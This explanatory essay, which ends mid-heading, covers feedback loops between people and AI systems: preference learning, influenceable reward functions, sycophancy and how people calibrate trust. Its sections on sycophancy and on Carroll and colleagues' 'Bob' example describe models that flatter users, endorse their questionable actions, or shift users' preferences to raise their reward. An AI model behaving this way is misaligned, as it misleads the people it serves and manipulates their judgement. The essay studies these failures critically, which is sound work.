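# Trust and human oversight when people and AI systems adapt to each other

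## How people and AI systems shape each other

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from records of human behaviour, such as what people write, which links they click, and which of two answers they prefer. The systems' outputs in turn change people, who may pick up a fact or a turn of phrase, take a different road to work, or put off a visit to the doctor. If developers then use records of this changed behaviour to train or judge the next version of the system, they create a feedback loop.

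Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, define "coevolution" as a process in which humans and algorithms continuously influence each other. They acknowledge that technology and society have always shaped each other, through the printing press, radio and television, and that librarians and friends recommended things long before software did. But they argue that AI has magnified five features of this relationship. AI recommendations now appear on every kind of online platform, persuade people because they fit the individual, and leave a record of both the suggestion and the choice that followed. Retraining is fast and needs little human supervision, and the number of interactions between people and items is enormous. The record probably matters most for a feedback loop, because a platform can use it as training data, whereas a television broadcaster could not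 see what each viewer did after an advertisement.

Each week, 1.2 billion people use OpenAI's products, chiefly the chatbot ChatGPT, according to the company's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). OpenAI sorts a monthly sample of consumer messages by topic. In September 2026, practical guidance such as how-to advice and tutoring made up 28.1% of the sample, writing 21.4% and requests for information 20.2%, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*.

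### Once round the loop

Health advice is a useful example because people often ask chatbots for it and the answers can change what they do. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons and 15% used them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Suppose one of these people has had a headache for four days and asks a chatbot whether it needs medical attention.

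The chatbot's answer originates in text that other people wrote. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over a vast collection of websites, books and forum posts. After each guess, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the text that actually came next more probable. A model that predicts medical pages and patients' forums well has learned a good deal about headaches, how people talk about them and what they commonly get wrong. After pretraining alone, however, it is not much use as an adviser, because it may continue a question with more questions, as a forum page might.

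Later training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, and then usually apply preference learning, in which people rate or compare the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. They also reward answers that pass an automatic check, such as code that passes a test. Very roughly, pretraining draws on what people have written and preference learning on what they approve of, so a change in either can affect the model.

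Suppose the chatbot replies that this is probably a tension headache and suggests two days of rest. The person rests, gives the answer a thumbs-up, and a week later writes on a forum that four-day headaches are usually tension and nothing to worry about. This leaves behind the conversation, the rating, the forum post, and a gap in a clinic's records where an appointment might have been. Some of this can reach a later model. The post may be included in its pretraining text, and so may the conversation, depending on the provider and the user's settings. Pew Research Center notes that some platforms have faced scrutiny for using people's health data to train language models.

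A chatbot's advice can also affect later answers without any retraining. In *OpenAI*, Kantrowitz interviewed Adam Fry, the consumer product lead for ChatGPT, who said the system runs a web search when a user asks about health. A forum post inspired by a chatbot's advice could therefore inform the answer another user gets as soon as a search engine has indexed it.

If the provider discards the conversation and the person never mentions the headache again, the loop does not close and the influence runs in only one direction. Even when the loop does close, the thumbs-up may be a poor record of how good the answer was, because the person gave it after a reassuring answer, before anyone knew what the headache was.

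### Recommenders and chatbots

Most research on these loops began with recommender systems, which pick videos, products, posts or routes for each user. Pedreschi and colleagues also count chatbots as recommenders, but chatbots work differently from recommender systems of this kind in ways that affect the loop.

A recommender system ranks items by how likely a particular user is to want them. It estimates this from what the user has clicked, watched or bought, and usually from the records of similar users. It then learns from the user's response. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) describes a cycle of prediction, interaction and retraining in which users react only to recommended items. A film that the system never shows to anyone gets no clicks, so the system gains no evidence for recommending it later.

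A chatbot typically serves everyone from one model. Its answers vary with the question, the earlier conversation and whatever the product stores about the user, but the model's weights are the same for everyone. Training on one group's ratings therefore changes the answers that everybody gets. The feedback loop is also usually slower than a recommender's, since a new model appears every few months, while a recommender can take in yesterday's clicks today. These differences are a matter of degree, because recommenders also pool data across users and chatbots are starting to store memories of individual people.

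Recommendations made to individuals can together produce a result nobody chose. Pedreschi and colleagues describe how, in 2017, Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small New Jersey town with narrow, hilly streets, until residents could not get out of their driveways. Each driver's route looked sensible. But the apps' suggestions influence where people drive, which changes travel times, and the apps base their next suggestions on those times.

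### Five points at which a loop can form

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, classify feedback loops in automated decisions about individuals by which step of the process the decision affects. With a bank loan, the process starts when someone applies. The quality that matters to the decision, written θ, is the applicant's ability to repay, which the lender cannot observe. The lender does have recorded features x, such as a credit score, and a model f turns these into a prediction, ŷ = f(x). The lender grants the loan (d = 1) if ŷ reaches a threshold and refuses it (d = 0) otherwise. It later learns the outcome y, whether the borrower repaid, and can add the pair (x, y) to the data for retraining. A feedback loop exists wherever the decision d alters one of the other steps.

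An AI system can change who uses it, which Pagan and colleagues call a sampling feedback loop. Their example is speech recognition that works worse for non-native speakers. If those speakers give up on the product, the company receives recordings mainly from native speakers, and the next model works even worse for those who left. This is hard to detect from the company's own data because the affected users are no longer in it.

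In an individual feedback loop, the decision changes the person (θ). A news recommender that keeps promoting one kind of article may shift a reader's political opinion, and the reader's later clicks then reflect the new opinion. A feature feedback loop changes only the recorded features (x). When a borrower repays a loan, their credit score rises, and the next lender's model uses the higher score. Researchers cannot always tell the two loops apart. A student who prepares for an admissions test may have learned something or only become better at the test, and Pagan and colleagues admit that much of the literature does not clearly separate the two kinds of change.

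In an outcome feedback loop, a decision based on a prediction affects the outcome being predicted, y. For example, a lender that predicts a high risk of default may grant the loan at a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The loop closes if the borrower defaults and the lender uses that default to retrain or test its model.

The remaining kind, the machine learning (ML) model feedback loop, acts on the training set. For example, a hiring algorithm gets job performance data only for the people the employer hired. This can happen without anyone changing their behaviour, because the decision determines which outcomes the developer sees. Retraining alone does not create such a loop. If the same data would arrive whatever the system decided, the model retains information from past data, but its decisions do not affect what it learns from.

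Pagan and colleagues also simulated each kind of feedback loop on an imaginary platform with 1,000 users in two groups and a single item to recommend. To model a sampling loop, they made users leave if they did not get the recommendation, and drew each newcomer's group at random in proportion to the groups' current sizes. The group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps and then stayed at that size. To model an individual loop, they moved each user's interest towards whatever the system had recommended, and the two groups drifted to opposite extremes. In the feature loop, the system began by underestimating one group's interest, but the error disappeared as it recorded more of that group's clicks. Because the researchers wrote the rules of behaviour, the simulations cannot show how common these effects are on real platforms. They do show that a feedback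 loop's effect depends on which step it passes through, and that such loops are not necessarily harmful.

Several loops can operate together. The headache case seems to involve all five, though they fit it less closely than they fit a loan, because a chatbot gives advice but leaves the decision to someone else, and its developer seldom learns what happened next. The answer may still change what the person believes about headaches and how they describe the next one. If resting was a mistake, it changes the course of the illness. People who get bad advice may stop asking, and only conversations that took place can become training data.

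### How this differs from model collapse

Readers who have heard of AI systems "training on their own output" may be thinking of model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in a model that developers repeatedly train on model-generated data. The problem comes from the data. Machine text accumulates on the web, developers collect it along with other text, and rare or unusual material drops out over successive rounds of training.

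Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, place the human loop "one step upstream", meaning that people change before anyone records what they do. In the forum post about headaches, for example, the medical claim came from a chatbot, but a person typed every word, so a filter that removes machine-generated text would rightly let it through.

The difference matters for remedies. Developers can guard against model collapse by keeping text from before the spread of chatbots, filtering out synthetic material, or paying people to write new text. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that these measures can keep training text clean. But the measures cannot make the writers independent of AI again, and a sample of people whom AI has not influenced may be getting hard to find.

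The strength of the upstream loop is still an open question. Experiments have found evidence for separate parts of it, including homogenisation, a fall in the variety of what a population writes, thinks or chooses. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say that nobody has yet studied the full loop, in which AI systems make human work more uniform and are then trained on that work.

### Trust, reliance and delegation

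Whether an AI system's output changes people depends on how they judge and use it. Trust here means a person's belief that the output is good enough to act on. Reliance is what the person then does with the output, whether they act on it, alter it or set it aside. Trust and reliance often do not match. A patient may believe a chatbot's reading of a lab result but still see the doctor, and a clerk may doubt a fraud alert but approve it because forty more are waiting.

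More trust in an AI system is not always better. Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system is accurate and low where it is not. For example, a chatbot might be reliable on common headaches but unreliable on rare drug interactions. A user with calibrated trust would act on its answers about headaches and check its answers about drug interactions. To do this, the user has to know where the chatbot fails, and a fluent answer does little to reveal that.

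Asking for information is also different from handing over a decision. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno reserve the term "AI delegation" for cases where someone uses an AI system's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with little independent checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less thought than they would otherwise have given it. Asking a chatbot what causes headaches isn't necessarily delegation, but cancelling an appointment because the chatbot said to rest probably is.

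Surveys are much better at measuring how often people ask AI for advice than how often they delegate decisions to it. AP's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) describes Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week and uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether an ailment justifies time off for an appointment, which comes close to delegation. But the same article cites a poll in which about eight in ten US adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, while about three in ten had sought it from AI, so many people use the chatbot in addition to a doctor. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno think there is too little evidence to say how widespread delegation is, since most studies measure intentions or self-reported use.

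Conversation logs offer a more direct view of whether people check AI answers. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, an opt-in panel of Americans shared a year of ChatGPT conversations. Users asked for evidence in 0.22% of the political conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. These figures suggest that people do little checking inside the chat, but the logs don't show whether they checked answers elsewhere, such as in a newspaper.

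Newer products let people hand over whole tasks. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes OpenAI's "dots", AI agents that act without a prompt. They monitor a user's email and calendar, browse websites and can pay for purchases, though the user confirms every payment. This confirmation is a small example of human oversight, which means the arrangements people use to check, correct or stop an AI system. Other examples are a radiologist who reviews a program's reading of a scan and a team that tests a model and can block its release.

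Human oversight can be formally in place and do very little. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that when work is fast or plentiful, the human role can shrink to approving whatever the machine proposes. They ask whether the person has the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest the output. A user who receives one payment request a week can look into it, but an approval button offers much less protection when sixty requests arrive each day.

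## Training AI on human choices and approval

When a user approves a payment that an AI agent has proposed, the developer may record the approval and use it to train the next model. AI systems learn much of what they know about people's wishes from records like this, and how well they learn it depends on what a choice or rating reveals about the person who made it.

### From behaviour to a reward score

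Pretraining teaches a model to imitate written text, so the model picks up people's habits at roughly the rate they appear in that text. If one in ten replies to a question on a forum recommends rest, a model that imitates the forum well will recommend rest about one time in ten.

Developers turn clicks and ratings into a reward, a number that the system is trained to maximize. In a recommender system trained this way, each click usually counts as reward as soon as the user makes it. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is closer to a real judgement than a click is, but only some users press the button, and a thumbs-up from a generous user means less than one from a strict user. Paired comparisons avoid part of this problem by asking a rater to pick the better of two answers to the same question, which is often easier than deciding whether an answer deserves six or seven out of ten.

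To train on comparisons, a developer has to convert them into scores. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. Suppose there are three answers to the question about the four-day headache. Answer A says it is probably tension and suggests rest, answer B adds a list of warning signs, and answer C tells the person to see a doctor. If 75 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the odds are 3 to 1, and A's score is higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. If 60 of 100 prefer B to C, B's score is higher than C's by about 0.41. A's score is then about 1.50 higher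 than C's, so the formula predicts that 82% of raters would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them.

A chatbot can write more answers than people can compare, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to score an answer to a given question. They adjust it so that its scores predict the raters' recorded choices as well as possible. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually penalize the chatbot for moving too far from the original model, because heavy training on an imperfect score tends to produce answers that exploit the score's flaws.

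This procedure can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose that agreeing with the user adds 0.8 to an answer's score and a factual error subtracts 0.5. An agreeable wrong answer then scores 0.3 higher than a blunt correct one, so about 57% of raters would choose it. A model that copied the raters' choices would give the wrong answer about 57% of the time, but one trained to get the highest score would give it nearly every time, unless the penalty prevented this.

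The scores are a good guide to what people want only under fairly demanding assumptions. Raters must be able to recognise the answer they really want, and they must choose it. Their preferences must also be stable, and the model's answers must not change the standard by which people judge them. The formula allows for random slips by giving the lower-scoring answer some chance of being chosen, but it cannot correct a mistake that most raters share.

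Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call the Bradley-Terry model "clearly wrong" as a description of how people give feedback. In one of their examples, a program that treats a weak chess player's moves as evidence of what the player wants may conclude that the player is trying to lose. The headache raters' choices could be misread in the same way, because most of the raters are not doctors.

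### Whether people are sincere when they train an AI

People may also choose differently because they know a machine will learn from their choices. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it racist and sexist material, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Tay attracted people who wanted to cause trouble, so the case is weak evidence of how ordinary raters behave.

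Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested ordinary people with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

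In the first experiment, 213 people recruited online each accepted or rejected 24 offers from a $10 pot. The researchers told them that half the offers came from another person and half from an AI. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair. They told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers. The two groups treated fair offers about the same.

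Participants may have rejected more unfair offers out of self-interest, since a fairer AI would offer them more money in the later session. The second experiment added a group of 107 people who trained an AI that would play only against others. They rejected unfair offers about as often as the 127 people who were training an AI for themselves, and both groups rejected more than the 101 people in the control group. Self-interest therefore does not seem to explain the change, though Treiman and colleagues note that people might have hoped others would do the same for them.

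Participants gave up very little by rejecting an offer. At the end of the session, the researchers picked one of the 24 rounds at random and paid a bonus of 5% of what the participant had earned in it. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost 15 cents if that round was picked, or less than a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, so the effect might shrink or vanish with much larger sums.

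Some of the difference could also come from people in the training groups feeling watched, whether or not they thought about teaching an AI. They saw a picture of a webcam in every round, as a reminder that an AI would learn from them, while the control group saw no webcam.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants later played the game again after the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers than those who had not. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit.

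It is less clear whether people meant to teach the AI anything. Kool told Washington University in St. Louis that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and that training might have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) examined this with three further experiments, in which the AI would learn to respond to offers instead of making them. Participants, or other people, would make proposals to it in a later session. A calculating participant would accept low offers, which earns money immediately and teaches the AI to accept low offers later. Participants still rejected low offers, and the researchers conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation. That seems plausible, but someone who had decided after careful thought that fairness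 was worth a few cents would have made the same choices.

The participants may have been sincere, since someone could accept $2 in private and still think that an AI shouldn't offer people $2. If a developer wants an AI that people consider fair, the choices people make while training it could be better evidence than their ordinary choices. But they are worse evidence of what people will accept when they aren't training an AI. If the habit persists, the developer can't fix this by collecting ordinary choices later, because those will have changed too.

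The experiments show that telling people about training can be enough to change the data they provide. But they used one game with tiny stakes, so they don't show how much the people who rate chatbot answers adjust their ratings. Paid raters often work from written guidelines, which already ask them to set aside some of their own tastes.

### Why a satisfied user may be the wrong target

Carroll and colleagues examine the assumption that preferences are stable and that the system does not affect them. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. At each step the world is in a state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the move, and the system tries to maximise the total reward over a horizon of H steps.

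In that description the reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on θ, which here stands for everything in a person's mind that affects how they judge an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can change the person as well as the world. The same person may then score the same event differently at different times, and the mathematics alone doesn't determine which score to use.

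The main example is a man called Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Seeing the content makes him a conspiracy theorist, and being left alone returns him to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores being shown the content at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once converted, he scores them at +100 and −100.

Suppose the system counts Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and they argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time do something similar. Over H steps, showing him the content every time earns −100 at the first step and +100 at each later one, for a total of −100 + 100(H − 1). Leaving him alone earns 10H. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns more, 20 against 0. Over three steps, showing him the content earns more, 100 against 30. The best plan over any horizon longer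 than two steps is therefore to convert Bob, although he objects at the start. This happens even if the system has no goal of spreading conspiracy theories, because it counts his later satisfaction in the same way as his earlier objection.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases in which a person can change once and cannot change back. If the changed person can be kept more satisfied on average than the original person ever could be, a system that plans far enough ahead always does best by changing them.

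Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, but it can make other problems worse. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A system that looks only one step ahead ignores that loss, so it keeps serving clickbait. A longer horizon would let it learn that the lost trust outweighs the click.

### Why Bob's original preferences are not a safe guide either

An alternative is to record Bob's preferences at the start and judge all later outcomes by them. If the system records them before he becomes a conspiracy theorist, this works, and the system leaves him alone. But if it first records them afterward, its best plan is to keep him a conspiracy theorist. If he then lost interest by chance, the system would do best to convert him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking him again from time to time might not help, because a converted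 Bob would sincerely ask for more of the same.

Serving a person's original preferences can also lead the system to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a poet's life, which he turns out to hate. He scores each day as a poet at −10, even though the plan succeeds at every step by his original standard.

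Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate a similar problem for a whole population with personal assistants. Each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values and, at every step, moves it a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values. If λ is 0.1 and a user's values suddenly move from 0 to 1 and stay there, the estimate reaches only about 0.65 after ten steps. In the simulation, the assistant also pulls the user back towards this outdated estimate. Tomašev and colleagues find that a strong, fixed pull can stop people from adapting when conditions in society change. The simulation shows that an assistant could be faithful to its user's past values and still do harm. It can't show that real assistants have this effect, or how strong it is, because the researchers wrote the pull into the model.

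### Eight ways to decide whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system serving a user who can change. The table shows what the system would do with Bob under each objective, and the problems with that objective.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | The system converts him, if the horizon is longer than two steps | It can pay to make people easier to satisfy |
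| Final reward | The person at the end | The system converts him, even over a single step | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | He stays as the system found him | It can entrench old preferences, or pursue them to the person's cost |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | The system leaves him alone | It can still push the would-be poet into misery |
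| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | The system leaves him alone | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | He stays as the system found him | It misses later costs, as with clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen in advance | It depends on the version chosen | Somebody has to make that choice |
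| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that the system could bring about | The system leaves him alone | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

ParetoUD is one of two objectives that Carroll and colleagues propose themselves. It lets a system influence a person only if every version of that person would rate the result at least as highly as the system doing nothing. A good tutor might pass this test if the student would approve of the lessons both before and after taking them. The two versions of Bob disagree completely, so the system can do nothing for him. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

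They compare standard preference learning for chatbots to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Training will therefore tend to reward answers that win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving something out.

Another example from Carroll and colleagues suggests that a cleverer formula would not solve the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She hates being nudged when she is tired but is glad of it once she has exercised. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a formula that uses only the scores has to treat them alike. Distinguishing the two cases requires a view about which kinds of influence are legitimate, and the scores do not contain one.

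One can object that the arithmetic depends on made-up numbers. If ordinary Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps he should score the first exposure at −1,000. Carroll and colleagues reply that converted Bob could then raise his own scores too, and the two could keep responding to each other this way forever. This seems right to me, but it is also a reason not to add up their scores at all, since a point from one Bob may not be worth the same as a point from the other.

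Bob, Diana and the poet are also invented examples, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users.

### Limiting how far a system may move people

Kanwal and Tran (2026) reply in *Constructive Alignment* that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not always bad. They criticise ParetoUD because it would so often recommend doing nothing, and they propose limiting influence instead of ruling it out. Their method compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those expected under a baseline, such as life without the system. The distance between the two must stay below a maximum, δ_max, at each step, and the sum of the distances over all steps must stay within a budget, B.

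Suppose a user's appetite for short clips, on a scale from 0 to 1, would have stayed at 0.30 without a video app, but rises to 0.35, then 0.40, then 0.45 with it. The distances from 0.30 are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, which add up to 0.30. A maximum distance of 0.12 would rule out the third step, and a budget of 0.25 for the total would rule out the whole sequence.

Kanwal and Tran describe the maximum as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline at any one time, so a system could reach the maximum in a single step. The budget also counts a lasting change again at every step. If a tutor gives a student a permanent love of reading, the total keeps growing for as long as the student keeps reading. Designers could fix both problems by measuring the change from one step to the next instead.

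Choosing the baseline is harder. Life without the system is a reasonable comparison when the worry is manipulation, but Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might be better compared with a human tutor. They also accept that a no-intervention baseline suits some people badly. Someone with an addiction may need help to change course, and a strict limit would restrict that help as much as it restricts manipulation. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the baseline, the budget or how to measure distance, so whoever sets them still has to decide which changes in a person are acceptable.

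### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. It is the clearest case so far of training on approval going wrong. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

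OpenAI explained the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that users' ratings can favour more agreeable answers. The standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested specifically for sycophancy, and the company went ahead.

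OpenAI had therefore used approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, so the release decision could not catch a fault that came from training on approval. The testers' unease was the only evidence in this account against releasing the model. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up data, so how much that data contributed to the fault remains the company's own estimate.

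In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues studied the wider pattern by comparing how 11 AI models and human respondents reacted to things that users said they had done. The models affirmed the users' actions 49% more often than people did, even in cases that involved deception or illegality, according to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026). The 49% is relative, so if people had approved of 40 actions in every 100, the models would have approved of about 60.

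The researchers also tested how such answers affect people. An earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. One used imagined conflicts, and in the other participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Some participants got a sycophantic model and others got one that was less ready to take their side. Those with the sycophantic model became less willing to repair the conflict. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to use it again.

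The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. This may be why they made people less willing to make amends, though the researchers present it as an exploratory finding.

People gave the higher ratings after a conversation that had also changed how they saw their own dispute, so the model had influenced their judgment before they rated it. A developer who used those ratings for preference learning would reward the answers that made people less willing to apologise. The experiments did not test this, since nobody trained a new model on the ratings. They also measured people's intentions right after a conversation, which is weaker evidence of dependence than months of actual use would be.

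Developers can measure sycophancy and train against it. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5 system card (August 2025) that it scored the model's answers for sycophancy on conversations typical of real use and used those scores as a reward signal in training. On OpenAI's own test, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users. Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool released in October 2025, lets outsiders run similar checks. One AI model plays the user in a long conversation, and another grades the replies for sycophancy and other faults.

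These results suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy a good deal once they look for it. But measuring sycophancy requires a standard for how much agreement is right. Cheng and colleagues used human respondents as the comparison, and people can be too harsh or too lenient. A model that learned to contradict users who were right would score well on a poorly designed test and give worse advice. Hopkins and colleagues describe developers' efforts as uneven and only partly transparent, and call for independent evaluation with validated measures, both before and after release.

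## When people trust an AI output

In the sycophancy experiments, people trusted a model more when it took their side, so trust can rise without any gain in accuracy. People who ask a chatbot a question usually can't tell directly whether the answer is right, so they rely on other cues, such as how earlier answers turned out, how well this one reads, how sure it sounds and whether they know a machine wrote it. They also have to decide whether checking is worth the effort.

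### From algorithm aversion to chatbots

People may start out with a high opinion of algorithms and lose it after watching one fail, which could explain two early experimental findings that seem to conflict. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", in which people reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In 2019, Logg and colleagues described "algorithm appreciation", in which people follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than another person. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite the two findings as evidence that reliance on machines is neither automatic nor uniform.

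Those studies came before chatbots that hold a conversation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided alone. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers. People rated the AI adviser as much more trustworthy than the human one, by 0.92 standard deviations. But they decided to give similar amounts, averaging £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could easily be due to chance.

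One reason may be that the AI and human advisers gave such similar advice. When advisers named a sum, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. Yet when the researchers asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. Maier and colleagues think the model adapted to each user's point of view during the conversation. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would follow an AI's advice more than a person's if the two differed.

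People can also come to rely less on an AI that has made no mistakes. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants made a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always appropriate, and they never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance still accepted less of the advice as the session went on, apparently because they tired of weighing each recommendation against their own opinion.

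Another group received AI advice on only some decisions, and the researchers told them that the AI would be selective. In this group, self-described experts accepted more of the advice they received, while people who thought they knew little tended to accept less. The researchers had randomly chosen which decisions came without advice, so better advice can't explain the difference.

### Fluency, references and the cost of checking

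Coherent prose and a confident tone can lead people to overestimate how reliable an answer is, according to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025). References also raise trust, even when they are irrelevant or the model has made them up. These are reasonable signs of reliability in human writing, because someone who knows nothing about drug interactions will struggle to write a polished page about them. But a language model can write an equally polished page whether or not the content is true.

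Chatbots also mention authorities far more often than they give users a way to look them up. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from two collections of real conversations. Where the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address.

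The user questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of those pairs. Rutgers University's panel asked for evidence far less often, partly because Biswas and Lin also count corrections and messages such as "Are you sure?" One of their collections contains only conversations that users chose to share publicly, and these may be unusual. An AI model sorted the replies, and neither collection records what people looked up elsewhere.

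It can be sensible not to check an AI's answer. If an answer has probability p of being wrong and acting on a wrong answer would do harm L, a check that always catches the error prevents p × L of harm on average. If 5% of answers are wrong and a check takes two minutes, checking is worthwhile only when a mistake would be worse than losing 40 minutes. A bad film recommendation is near that threshold, while a missed drug interaction is far above it.

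### Measuring reliance

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by watching what people do. When the answer is a number, a common measure is the weight on advice, which divides the distance a person moved by the distance to the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose someone expects a journey to take 40 minutes, an AI system says 60, and the person settles on 55. The weight is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 15/20 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If the advice matches the initial estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, even though the agreement may have made the person much more confident.

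We can't tell from a weight of 0.75 whether the person relied on the advice too much or too little. If the journey takes 60 minutes, they should have adopted the advice completely. If it takes 42, following the advice increased their error from 2 minutes to 13. Over-reliance means acting on an output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or discounting one that is right. Even a good adviser is sometimes wrong, so researchers need many cases with known answers to tell whether someone's trust is calibrated.

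Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, measured both under-reliance (not agreeing with a right answer) and over-reliance (agreeing with a wrong one). They gave 192 people who did not work in medicine eight hard medical questions, each with a language model's answer, and let them follow links or search the web before deciding. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants who saw the answers with no extra information agreed with 82.7% of the right ones and 51.7% of the wrong ones.

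The participants agreed with the AI 67.4% of the time, but this rate alone doesn't show whether they could tell good answers from bad. People who accepted two-thirds of the answers at random would have had nearly the same rate, but would have decided correctly only half the time. The participants decided correctly about 66% of the time, so they had some ability to tell the difference.

### Why calibration gets harder as systems improve

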